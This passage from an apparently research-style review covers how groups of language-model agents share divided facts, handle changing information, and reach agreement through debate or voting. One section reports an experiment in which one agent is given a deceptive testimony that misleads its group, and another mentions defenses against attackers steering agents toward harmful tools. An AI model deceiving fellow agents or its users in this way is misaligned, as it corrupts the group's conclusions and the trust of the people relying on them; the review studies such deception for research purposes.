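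Their example for the first requirement is similar to the earlier dice example. One agent knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. The agents learn whether the two match if they exchange the types, but learn nothing if they exchange only their estimates of the probability of a match. In a fuller version of the task, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and passing on the facts gave it in all 60.

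For the second requirement, one agent held a repair manual and another knew the error code to look up. With a tight limit on message length, the group answered 74 of 100 questions when the agent with the manual sent as much of it as would fit, and all 100 when the other agent began by telling it the code. For the third, Chu and Shen compressed a manual of 1,024 entries so that all of it reached the reader. The reader got 3 of 25 questions wrong, but answered all 25 correctly when it could reason for up to eight times as long. Using the facts is rarely the problem in HiddenBench, perhaps because its tasks contain only a handful of them.

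### Two agents with complementary clues

In *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025), two agents know from the start that their information differs. Alice can see only which shape belongs in each position, and Bob can see only the colour of each shape. They exchange messages and correct their own copies of the puzzle until both copies are right or they run out of turns. If each sends everything it knows, they can finish in two turns.

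The table shows the percentage of five-piece puzzles solved. The last two columns give results when the program told each agent which positions were still wrong, either in its own copy only (second-to-last column) or in both copies (last column).

| Model | One agent, all clues | Two agents, no feedback | Feedback on own copy | Feedback on both copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
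| Claude 4.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 96.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 100 | 66.7 | 86.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 43.3 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2-11B | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5-turbo solved every puzzle alone but none with a partner, whose messages it tended to ignore. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 usually sent all their information at once, while most weaker models sent one piece at a time. Claude 3.5 did much worse when its feedback also covered errors in its partner's copy, which it couldn't see. With 30 puzzles per condition, that drop is too large to be chance, but several of the smaller differences could be.

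Cadet and colleagues noticed in early tests that some agents shared nothing. They suspected that these agents assumed their partner could see their moves, so they added a line to the prompt saying that the partner could see only the message. Apparent poor cooperation can therefore come from a misunderstanding about who sees what. AsymPuzl is easier than HiddenBench in that the prompt tells each agent what its partner lacks and no shared facts point to a wrong answer.

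### Controlling who speaks and when

HiddenBench's agents speak in a fixed order. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, replace that order with a controller that decides after each message what the group should do next:

1. Each agent privately reports how likely it thinks each option is.
2. The controller measures how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, how long the discussion has been, and whether the last message added new evidence or repeated old points. It also checks whether the group has become confident on little evidence.
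3. It chooses one of four instructions: challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, offer a new fact, or contribute a concise piece of evidence.
4. The first two instructions go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's, and the other two to the agent that has spoken least.

Across 15 models on HiddenBench, groups averaged 28.5% with a fixed speaking order and 84.3% with a controller that followed simple written rules. Agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them averaged 73.1%.

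Part of the improvement may come from how the prompts in Consilience label facts, rather than from the controller. These prompts list the facts that everyone can see separately from those that only the agent can see, and include a request to share relevant evidence. The original HiddenBench prompt does neither, and the results for the fixed order appear to follow HiddenBench's own procedure. Removing any one of the four instructions lowered accuracy by less than five points on average, which suggests that no single decision by the controller is crucial.

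The paper's title refers to an additional statistical check, which tries out the possible instructions and rejects those that score too badly. Its guarantee applies to the designers' own score for the state of the discussion, not to the correctness of the answers. On the 12 models that Babu and colleagues tested both ways, the rule-based controller averaged about 83% with the check and 82% without it.

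Consilience also reports a second set of tasks, about planning group trips, in which groups with divided facts outscored agents with all the facts. Agents with all the facts scored 36.6% without discussion, while groups with divided facts scored 49.8% in ordinary discussion and 66.8% with the best controller. The hidden-profile design treats the score with all the facts as the best a group could do, but discussion can evidently help agents reason as well as share facts. A group that matches its members' full-information score may therefore still be communicating badly.

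### One false report among the true ones

The private facts in these experiments are all true. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one agent lies. Five agents try to work out where an object ended up after several moves, none of which all five saw. In one story, Amelia moves a turnip from the green pantry to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry. Hannah and Lucas both see the last move. In the honest condition Hannah reports it, and in the deceptive condition she claims that the turnip later went back into the bottle.

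Yan and colleagues ran 120 such stories in both conditions with groups of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. They counted a run as a success when at least three of the other four agents named the true location. The success rate was 72.5% when everyone was honest and 14.2% when one agent lied. Grok 4.5 had the highest rate in the honest condition and the lowest in the deceptive one. When the groups with a liar failed, about half settled on the false location and half reached no agreement.

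The honest groups did much better than most groups on HiddenBench. Yan and colleagues required every agent to give its testimony before the discussion began, which is much like forced disclosure. Their models were also newer, and no shared facts pointed to a wrong answer.

The lie had most of its effect as soon as the agents read one another's testimony. About 85% of the final difference between the conditions was already present before the open discussion started. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key agent gave its testimony and then left. When its testimony contained nothing useful, the others still found the truth in 93 of 120 stories, so they had enough evidence without it. When it lied, they found the truth in only 37.

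Some of this reasoning is defensible. The extra move Hannah reports doesn't contradict Lucas's account, because he may have left before it happened. An agent that trusts both witnesses should conclude that the turnip is in the bottle. Invented moves like this one were the most damaging of the three kinds of lie that Yan and colleagues tried. To resist them, an agent would need a reason to doubt a witness, such as nobody else having seen the last move.

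Adding three observers with no evidence of their own made the group more cautious. When the observers took part in the discussion, majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but majorities for the true one fell too.

### Groups that mix models

There is little evidence on whether mixing models helps when the facts are divided. In AsymPuzl, the false-testimony study and HiddenBench's main comparison, each group consisted of copies of one model. Babu and colleagues ran the closest test, using HiddenBench's 58 four-agent tasks. They put Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Phi-4 and Mistral-24B in one group and rotated them through the four positions, so that each model held each position's private fact once. They also tested each model in a group of four copies of itself.

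The table gives separate averages for the four mixed arrangements and the four single-model groups, with ranges in brackets. Both averages weight each model equally, so a difference between them can't come from one set of groups having stronger members.

| Controller | Mixed groups | Single-model groups |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 91.4% (87.9–96.6) | 93.5% (91.4–94.8) |
| Small trained network | 86.2% (77.6–89.7) | 85.8% (81.0–87.9) |
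| Language model | 86.2% (82.8–89.7) | 91.4% (89.7–93.1) |
| Language model that can end the discussion | 88.4% (82.8–93.1) | 90.5% (81.0–98.3) |

Mixing these four models brought no clear benefit and may have done slight harm. Babu and colleagues conclude from the rotations that it matters which model receives which fact. That is plausible, but under the written rules the best and worst arrangements differ by only five tasks out of 58, and random variation could explain some of that gap. All of these groups had a controller drawing out their facts. Without one, a model that readily volunteers information might make up for others that don't, or a persuasive model might end the discussion too early.

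In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on a maze task in which two agents each see about half of the maze and must agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone, even when the single agent also had to combine two half-maps. In one failed run, two copies of Grok 3 exchanged their maps, but one gave coordinates as row and column and the other read them as column and row.

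In mixed pairs, the result depended heavily on which agent spoke first. A strong model such as o3 opened by defining its coordinates and asking for the cells it couldn't see, which gave a weaker partner a format to follow. Much of the gap closed when a stronger model wrote the first few messages and a weaker one then took over. Experiments on mixed groups whose members hold different facts should rotate the speaking order independently of who holds which fact. Otherwise, an advantage from speaking first could look like an advantage from holding a particular fact.

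## Information that changes during a run

In the hidden-profile experiments, the facts stay the same throughout each run, but at work they can change while agents are still discussing what to do. For example, a supplier may raise its prices, a colleague may withdraw a report, or a client may move a deadline.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose two agents are deciding whether to send trucks over a bridge. "Shifting information" could then mean any of four things.

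| What changes | Example | What a sound agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about a fixed fact | A second inspector reports on the bridge's condition last night | Weighs the new report together with all the earlier ones |
| The fact itself | The bridge was open and has now closed | Stops treating old reports as a guide to the present, and rechecks any plan that relied on them |
| A false report is corrected | The inspector's office withdraws a report of a crack | Removes the report's effect, including on conclusions drawn from it, and keeps everything else |
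| The payoffs | The client adds a bonus for early delivery | Keeps its beliefs and works out again which action pays best |

Logicians call the response to new evidence about a fixed fact "revision" and the response to a changed fact "update". According to *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, revision means deciding which old beliefs to give up, while update means deciding what must have happened in the world to produce the new observation.

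An agent often can't tell whether it needs to revise a belief that was wrong or update one that is out of date. In an example from *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates*, a reasoner believes that a bird has a broken wing and then finds that it doesn't. Either the wing has healed or the original belief was wrong, and the reasoner can't tell which from the new observation alone. Recording times helps, because "The bridge was open at nine" remains true after the bridge closes at ten. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) notes that revision still works in a changing world if each statement includes a time.

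*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) uses the fact that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change a rational player's choices. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defection is still the best response if every payoff is ten times larger. But if only the reward for mutual cooperation rises, from 2 to 4, cooperation becomes the best response to a cooperator. An experiment that includes both changes can show whether agents react to the incentives or just to new numbers.

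### Two agents that forget at different rates

A change in the world can make two agents disagree even when they see the same signals. Suppose the world is in state A or state B, and each signal points to the true state two times in three. A signal for A then doubles the odds on A, and a signal for B halves them. Both agents start at even odds and keep a score *s*, where the odds on A are 2^*s* to 1. Each signal *x* is +1 if it points to A and −1 if it points to B.

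- The full-memory agent weighs all signals equally: new *s* = old *s* + *x*.
- The forgetful agent shrinks its old evidence first: new *s* = 0.8 × old *s* + *x*.

The first ten signals all favour A. The full-memory agent's score is then 10, and the forgetful agent's is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹, or about 4.46. The world then switches to B, and every later signal favours B. The forgetful agent's next score is 0.8 × 4.46 − 1, or about 2.57.

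| Signals for B | Full-memory score | Its probability of A | Forgetful score | Its probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.9% | 4.46 | 95.7% |
| 1 | 9 | 99.8% | 2.57 | 85.6% |
| 2 | 8 | 99.6% | 1.06 | 67.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 99.2% | −0.15 | 47.3% |
| 9 | 1 | 66.7% | −3.73 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 0 | 50.0% | −3.98 | 5.9% |
| 11 | −1 | 33.3% | −4.19 | 5.2% |

The forgetful agent favours B after three contrary signals. The full-memory agent needs ten to get back to even odds and an eleventh to favour B. From the third contrary signal to the ninth, the agents favour different states although they started from the same prior and saw the same data.

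The forgetful agent reacts faster to change but is less accurate when the world stays the same. Its score can't exceed 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, however many signals it sees, so it is never more than 97% sure of A. Even after ten correct signals, three misleading ones in a row would make it favour B, and the chance that any given three signals are all misleading is 1 in 27. If the world stays in state A for a long time, the forgetful agent favours B in about 15% of rounds, while the full-memory agent has less than a 0.1% chance of favouring B after 101 signals.

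Which agent reasons better depends on how often the state changes. If it never changes, the full-memory agent follows Bayes's rule exactly. If it has a 5% chance of switching before each signal, Bayes's rule requires an agent to allow for that. An agent that does so gives A a probability of 47% after ten signals for A and three for B, almost the same as the forgetful agent's. A researcher who never tells the agents how often the state may change therefore can't call either irrational.

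The possibility of change also affects what agents can learn from one another. *Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (Lévy, Pęski and Vieille, 2022) showed that any chance of change, however small, sharply limits the value of watching what others do, because a group stays responsive only if some members keep acting on fresh information. *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2018) found that rational agents can keep up with a changing fact if their neighbours have sufficiently diverse kinds of signals and the agents recognise which of their neighbours' information is old. Both results are mathematical and don't show whether language models meet these conditions.

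### How language models weigh old and new evidence

Some language models behave like the forgetful agent. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, gave small Llama, Mistral and Gemma models 100 observations and asked them to predict each next one. At observation 51, either the favoured side of a die changed or the average of a series of numbers moved from 2 to −2. The researchers then looked for the discount factor that best matched each model's predictions, where 1 means perfect memory. With only two possible states, this factor works the same way as the 0.8 in the example.

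The best-fitting factor was below 1 for every model, and lower for versions trained to follow instructions. But both tasks contained a switch, so a model that used all its evidence until it detected the switch, and only then dropped the old evidence, could also get a factor below 1. Running the same models on a series without a switch would help separate steady forgetting from a reaction to the switch.

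*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that when the average of a number series jumped from 300 to 700, a model's average prediction moved quickly, but its uncertainty rose and took longer to settle. An agent might therefore give the right answer while its uncertainty is still high, and be easy to persuade to change it.

Other experiments found that models overreacted to new evidence even when the underlying fact didn't change. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model that couldn't see its own first answer changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as a Bayesian observer would when advice opposed that answer, and about 1.1 times as much when advice supported it. The constructed forgetful agent treats signals for A and B alike, so a discount factor alone can't explain this difference. *LLM sequential decision making under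 uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also reports that all its models drew more from incoming data than a rational agent would. These results come from single models, but in a group each agent's message is new evidence to the others, so overreaction could spread.

### Noticing that a memory is out of date

In the example, it is clear which state each signal favours. In ordinary conversation, people often share news that makes an old belief false without mentioning that belief. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant notices. In one scenario, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions having broken a leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but the assistant should no longer suggest cycling.

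STALE contains 400 such scenarios, each with three questions and set within a conversation of up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In half the scenarios, the news concerns the same attribute as the old belief, as when a user who had lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in Portland. In the other half, the news concerns something else that indirectly affects the old belief, as with the broken leg. The table shows how often two systems answered correctly.

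| Question | Gemini-3.1-pro, same attribute | Gemini-3.1-pro, knock-on | CUPMEM, same attribute | CUPMEM, knock-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini-3.1-pro scored highest of the ordinary models, at 55.2% overall. When asked directly, it usually identified the old belief as out of date, but it often went along with requests that assumed the belief was still true. CUPMEM, a memory system that Chao and colleagues built, scored 68.0%. It keeps, replaces or retires each related memory when new information arrives. It runs on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% by itself. But CUPMEM did worse than Gemini on the commute question, which doesn't indicate that anything has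 changed.

Storing new evidence isn't enough. Another memory system, LightMem, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the first two kinds of question, but usually ranked the old evidence first. When it recalled an old memory alongside incoming evidence, it marked that memory for updating only 3.3% of the time.

Some of STALE's answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who lived in Portland mentions finding a desert scorpion in a boot, and the assistant is supposed to infer that the user has moved. A careful assistant might ask first, since the user could be travelling. STALE also tests only one assistant with one user, which is a more important limitation for studying groups. If the same weakness appears among agents, one that knows the bridge has closed might still help a partner plan a route across it. A researcher should therefore check how agents act on new information as well as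 whether they can repeat it.

### Corrections that arrive late

To correct for a false report, an agent must work out how much the report still affects its beliefs. Suppose the first of the ten signals for A turns out to be false. By then, it contributes only 0.8⁹, or 0.13, to the forgetful agent's score, so removing it lowers the score from 4.46 to 4.33. If the agent instead treats the correction as a fresh signal for B, its score falls to 2.57. An agent that keeps only a running score can't avoid this mistake, because it has no record of when the false signal arrived.

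Agents can also keep believing a false report after its source has left. In the test by Yan and colleagues where a witness lied and then left, 273 of the honest agents still referred to the lie in the third round, and 197 of those accepted it. Nobody had corrected the lie, so the test shows how long a false report lasts when it goes unchallenged. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports that deleting selected messages cut false answers from 58% to 2% in cases where agents had previously accepted a false claim. Deleting a claim is easier for agents to handle than correcting it, because a correction normally leaves both versions in the conversation.

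Delayed checking can also keep a belief from settling. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) models this with a checker that replies to an outdated version of a belief. Suppose an agent's estimate has been 1 unit too high for two rounds, and in each round a checker subtracts the previous round's error. The error then runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and keeps repeating this cycle. If the checker subtracted the current error instead, a single correction would remove it.

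### A disturbance in the middle of a debate

Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Heterogeneous Debate Engine*, interrupted groups of agents partway through a run. In each group, two teams of two agents debated the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The "similar" groups set Aristotle and Plato against Aquinas and Augustine, all of whom the researchers classed as virtue ethicists. The "different" groups set Aristotle and Aquinas against the utilitarians Mill and Bentham. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and differed only in the philosopher they played and the beliefs and texts that came with that role.

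At turn 4 of 10, a moderator introduced one of three disturbances. The moderator either asked whether pushing a person differs from pulling a lever, pointed out that tyrants have claimed to serve the greater good, or supposed that the five were murderers and the one was a scientist who could cure cancer. The researchers counted a later turn as coherent if it contained at least three words from a list of relevant terms.

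| | Different groups | Similar groups |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent turns after the disturbance | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Speed of return to the original topic (1 = next turn, 0 = never) | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The groups of differently designed agents stayed on a relevant subject in every turn, while the groups of similar agents mostly drifted into arguing about faith and reason. Neither kind of group reliably returned to the original topic.

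The gap is large, but it appears to come from only one debate for each combination of group and disturbance. Only the diverse groups contained utilitarians, who naturally talk about numbers of deaths, so a group made up entirely of utilitarians might have scored just as well. There was no undisturbed debate for comparison, so the similar groups might have wandered off topic anyway. Only the disturbance about the murderers and the scientist changed the facts of the case. An agent can also stay on topic without adapting, and the score doesn't show whether any agent changed its conclusion in response to a disturbance.

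### Checking belief updates against their evidence

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents keep their beliefs in an explicit record outside the language model. Each entry would contain the belief's strength and uncertainty, the evidence for it, the source's reliability, and the belief's vulnerability to manipulation. When a message calls for a change to a belief, a filter would compare the size of the change with the evidence and block large changes that have little support.

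For groups, the proposal also gives less weight to agreement that comes from a single source or from agents that seem to coordinate. For example, after ten signals for A, three independent signals for B should make the forgetful agent switch to B. But if three partners all repeat one sensor reading for B, the agent has received only one new signal, which should leave it 86% confident in A.

The researchers tested a prototype on two sets of tasks. On 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, unsafe responses fell from 67.9% to 8.2%, and the filter wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. On 400 cases in which an attacker tried to make an agent use a harmful tool, the attacker's success rate fell from 6.5% to zero. The tests measured individual responses and tool choices, not whether a group reaches the right belief. The paper also simulates belief change over several rounds, but these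 simulations use assumed random processes, not language models.

The proposed record has no separate field for dates. Unless the evidence entry includes a date, a report that was accurate in the morning could still support a belief after the facts change at noon.

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) measures whether a model's estimates change in response to evidence. It takes the share of sessions with new evidence in which the estimate moves noticeably, and subtracts the same share for sessions without new evidence. A model whose estimate moves in 80% of sessions with new evidence and 30% of those without would score 0.5. The benchmark applies this measure to single assistants tracking a user's opinions. The measure is more useful than the benchmark's other results, because the benchmark's formula for scoring resistance to drift gives a perfect score whenever the user's opinion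 stays the same, whatever the model does.

### Designing a mid-run change

Experiments that mix base models and change the facts or payoffs midway through a run are hard to find. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) is among the closest. It removes trees from a shared simulated world to imitate a failing resource, but it compares people with GPT-4 agents and doesn't mix models. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) proposes adding agents, changing the goal or altering the environment at a set point in training, but gives only expected outcomes. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) is more typical. Its prompt never changes during a simulation, which the paper lists as a limitation.

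To measure the effect of a change in information, a researcher needs to compare each run with a copy in which the information stays the same. The researcher can run a group for five rounds, save its complete state, and continue one copy with the change and another without it. If agreement falls from 80% to 50% with the change and from 80% to 70% without it, the change accounts for 20 points of the 30-point drop. The comparison is especially important when agents adapt to one another. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) points out that each agent's environment shifts whenever the others change their strategies. Sampling alone can make two copies diverge, so the researcher needs many such pairs. A third copy could receive an announcement that changes nothing, to show the effect of the interruption itself.

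*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with single agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The researchers gave seven models matched pairs of tasks, one original and one with an unannounced change, such as a folder that no longer accepts new files. On one set, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4%, partly because the researchers kept only changes that defeated the original solution. Telling the models about the change recovered a substantial part of the loss, so many failures came from not identifying what had changed. However, each change was present from the start of the task, so the agents had no earlier experience in the same run to unlearn.

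The change must also come early enough for the group to respond. Suppose that in the collective-risk game nobody has paid anything when the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.9. If this happens after round 5, the six players can still reach the 120-unit target by each paying 4 units in all five remaining rounds, which leaves each of them with 20. If it happens after round 6, they can raise at most 96 units, so even ideal players would do best to pay nothing and would look as if they had ignored the news.

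Delivering the news to agents at different times helps to identify why they disagree. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes that agents with the same model can reach different conclusions because their information differs in age, and can agree because all of it is equally old. It recommends recording when each agent obtained its information and where it came from. For the bridge, that record might look like this:

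| Time | Event | Agent 1's information | Agent 2's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Both agents read that the bridge is open | Correct | Correct |
| 10:00 | The bridge closes | Out of date | Out of date |
| 10:20 | Agent 1 reads the closure notice | Correct | Out of date |
| 10:40 | Agent 2 reads the same notice | Correct | Correct |

At 10:10 the agents may agree, but they are both wrong. At 10:30 they may disagree because only one of them has seen the notice. If they still disagree at 10:50, the delay no longer explains it, and the researcher can look for a difference in how they use the news. The record should also include what the scaffold put into each prompt, because an agent may have the notice in its memory without retrieving it. If the agents run on different models, the researcher should swap which model receives the news first. Otherwise, a model that always receives it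 late could wrongly appear resistant to new information.

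## What discussion does to disagreement

When agents have the same news and still disagree, researchers often let them argue. Suppose three of five agents think a town should build a bypass and two oppose it. After three rounds of discussion all five favour it, and the transcript alone doesn't show why. The two opponents may have learned something, such as the result of a traffic survey that only one agent had read. They may have followed the majority. Or all five may run on a model that tends to favour new roads, and the two opposed this one at first only because their prompts told them to.

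A researcher can tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Source of the agreement | Change to the experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Leave out the survey | The opponents stay opposed |
| Imitation | Show the agents one another's votes without the reasons | The opponents still switch |
| Shared training | Ask each agent alone, with no assigned stance | All five already favour the bypass |

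Artificial consensus is agreement that comes from imitation or shared training rather than from the evidence or the agents' assigned values. It is easiest to study on questions with a known answer, because a researcher can at least check whether the agents agreed on the right one.

### Debate compared with a simple vote

In multi-agent debate, agents answer the same question several times and read one another's answers in between:

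1. Each agent answers alone.
2. Each agent receives the others' answers and reasoning, along with its own, and answers again.
3. Step 2 repeats for a set number of rounds.
4. The program picks the most common final answer.

A group that skips steps 2 and 3 has taken a vote. Debate often beats a single agent, but so does voting, so a fair test compares debate with a vote on the first answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison with five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. The table shows average accuracy when every agent read every answer.

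| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting did better than debate on average with both models, though debate did slightly better on some sets, such as the medicine set with Qwen. Three GPT-4 agents did about equally well with and without debate on four of the sets. All these models are old, so the scores themselves are weak evidence about current systems.

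Some earlier reported gains from debate may come from how researchers extracted answers from the agents' replies. On a set of school maths problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with an older method of finding the final number in a reply. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%.

### Why debate can leave beliefs unchanged

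Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model. An agent has a weight for each possible answer, and it gives each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

With two possible answers, let *a* be the weight on the right one and *b* the weight on the wrong one. The agent's belief in the right answer is *p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*). If it reads *n* answers and *c* of them are right, its belief becomes:

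new *p* = (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Suppose all the agents start with the same weights and read all the answers. Each is right with probability *p*, so *c* is *np* on average. Since *a* = *p*(*a* + *b*), the average new belief is:

[*p*(*a* + *b*) + *np*] / (*a* + *b* + *n*) = *p*

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. For example, five agents each have weights of 3 and 2 and so start with a belief of 0.6. If all five answers are right, each agent's belief rises to 0.8, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 0.3. The expected belief across all possible outcomes is still 0.6.

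The theorem covers each agent's belief, not the accuracy of the group's vote, which can fall. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, but a vote after one round of debate is right only 66.7%. The agents' errors are independent before the debate and tend to cancel out, but afterwards every agent has been swayed by the same five answers.

The result depends on several assumptions:

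- Each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears, counting itself. This is true of identical agents that all hear one another, but it can fail when they are arranged in a line or a ring.
- Every answer has the same influence, however good or bad the reasoning behind it.
- An answer counts as new evidence each time an agent repeats it.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that all answers have equal influence. If a sound proof sways agents no more than a lucky guess does, debate cannot favour the truth. The Bayesian agents in Aumann's theorem instead work out what a speaker must have seen and don't count the same observation twice. The debate result therefore shows what happens if agents merely count opinions, but it doesn't establish whether language models do so.

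The evidence on that is mixed. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the Qwen agents over five rounds, and on six of the seven sets it changed by less than five points. On formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which fits the theory poorly. The tracked figures also appear to start after the first exchange, since the paper numbers the agents' initial answers as round 0. Single Qwen agents averaged 81.4% on arithmetic, while the debating agents averaged 54.0% in round 1. If the two figures are comparable, reading the other answers once lowered accuracy far more than the theory allows.

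Debate can help if right answers are more likely to survive than wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues stopped agents from changing an answer once it was right, average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. Real groups don't know in advance which answers are right, so the researchers also tried making agents favour the majority's answer. This improved on ordinary debate but didn't, on average, beat a majority vote without debate.

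### When different models agree

Agents that run on different models usually start with different beliefs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them individually. Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if all the agents hear one another and have the same total weight. If one agent has weights of 8 and 2 and the other has 4 and 6, their beliefs in the right answer are 0.8 and 0.4. After one exchange, their expected beliefs are 0.77 and 0.43, so the average is still 0.6.

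The stronger agent loses less if it is harder to sway. With weights of 80 and 20, it drops only to about 0.796, while the weaker agent still rises to 0.43, so the average of the two beliefs goes up. In this model, a mixed debate helps when the agents that are more often right are harder to sway. Choi and colleagues tested different personas on one AI model, but did not test different AI models.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) mixed different models in *HCP-MAD*. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B first answer a question separately. If they give the same answer, the system accepts it without a debate. Otherwise they debate, and if that fails, further agents vote. The table shows the results on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

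| How the system settled the question | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The two models agreed at once | 80.1% | 92.2% |
| They agreed after debating | 14.3% | 64.3% |
| Further agents voted | 5.6% | 62.2% |

Immediate agreement was a good sign that the answer was right, but a weaker one than it looks. Each model alone gets about 77% of these questions right. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would give the same wrong answer on fewer than 2% of questions. They did so on 6.3%, another case of different models tending to make correlated errors. Agreement is also partly a sign that a question is easy, and agreement between two answers from the same model would show that too.

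Mixing the models did seem to help. The full system scored 86.3% on MMLU with two models and 82.8% with one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the scores were 54.0% and 48.0%, a difference of 12 questions. However, the main results list only one single-model version, and it matters which model that version used, because Llama beats Qwen by six points on GPQA when each works alone.

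The benefit disappeared when one model was clearly better. On a set of common-sense questions, Qwen scored 85.2% and Llama 76.5% when each voted over several of its own answers, while the mixed system scored 84.9%.

When Liu and colleagues made models debate after they had already agreed, accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 86% and the amount of text doubled. In some debates, each model adopted the other's answer, so they still disagreed. The system ends a debate when this happens twice in a row. These swaps are hard to explain by evidence alone, since both models have just read the same two arguments.

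### Tracking facts through a discussion

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, built a test called DelibTrace to track what happens to the facts during discussion, which accuracy does not measure. It contains 710 ethical cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,044 news stories with a disputed yes-or-no question. In one ethical case, a woman has booked a trip abroad with her boyfriend, whose passport has expired. She has reminded him several times and now plans to say nothing more and go alone if necessary.

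GPT-5 split each case into about 12 to 16 short facts and marked those that could change someone's judgement as critical. It then divided them into four overlapping sets. Each agent received one set and a starting stance of yes or no, and wrote a post that was supposed to mention all its facts. Three rounds of discussion followed, with one of three communication structures:

- In a fully connected group, every agent reads every other agent's posts.
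- In a tree, each agent exchanges posts with the one above it and up to two below.
- In a chain, each agent exchanges posts only with its immediate neighbours.

To measure how many facts survive, Wan and colleagues use the Jaccard index, which is the number of facts that two sets have in common divided by the number that appear in either:

*J*(*X*, *Y*) = |*X* ∩ *Y*| / |*X* ∪ *Y*|

For the group score, *X* contains all the facts the agents received and *Y* contains all the facts in their latest posts. The agent score is the average of the same comparison for each agent separately.

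Suppose agent 1 receives facts 1, 2 and 3, and agent 2 receives facts 3, 4 and 5. After a round, agent 1 mentions facts 1, 3 and 4, and agent 2 mentions only fact 3. The group received five facts and still mentions three of them, so its score is 3/5, or 60%. Agent 1 kept two of its three facts and picked up a new one, which makes four facts in total, so its score is 2/4. Agent 2 kept one of its three facts and picked up none, so its score is 1/3. The average of the two agents' scores is about 42%.

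The agent score has a serious flaw, because it falls when an agent learns a new fact. If agent 1 hadn't picked up fact 4, its score would have been 2/3 instead of 2/4. On average, an agent in the news cases starts with 3.8 of the 8.2 critical facts. If every agent repeated every critical fact in every post, the information would be perfectly shared, but the agent score would be only about 46%. The drops of 60 to 85 points that the paper reports on this measure therefore exaggerate the damage, though the group score doesn't have this problem.

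Stance entropy measures how evenly the agents are split:

*H* = −Σ *p*(θ) log *p*(θ), summed over the stances θ = yes and no

Here *p*(θ) is the share of agents with stance θ. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy for four agents is 1 when they split two against two, 0.81 when they split three to one, and 0 when they all agree.

The table shows the group score for critical facts after the third round. All the groups started at or very near 100%.

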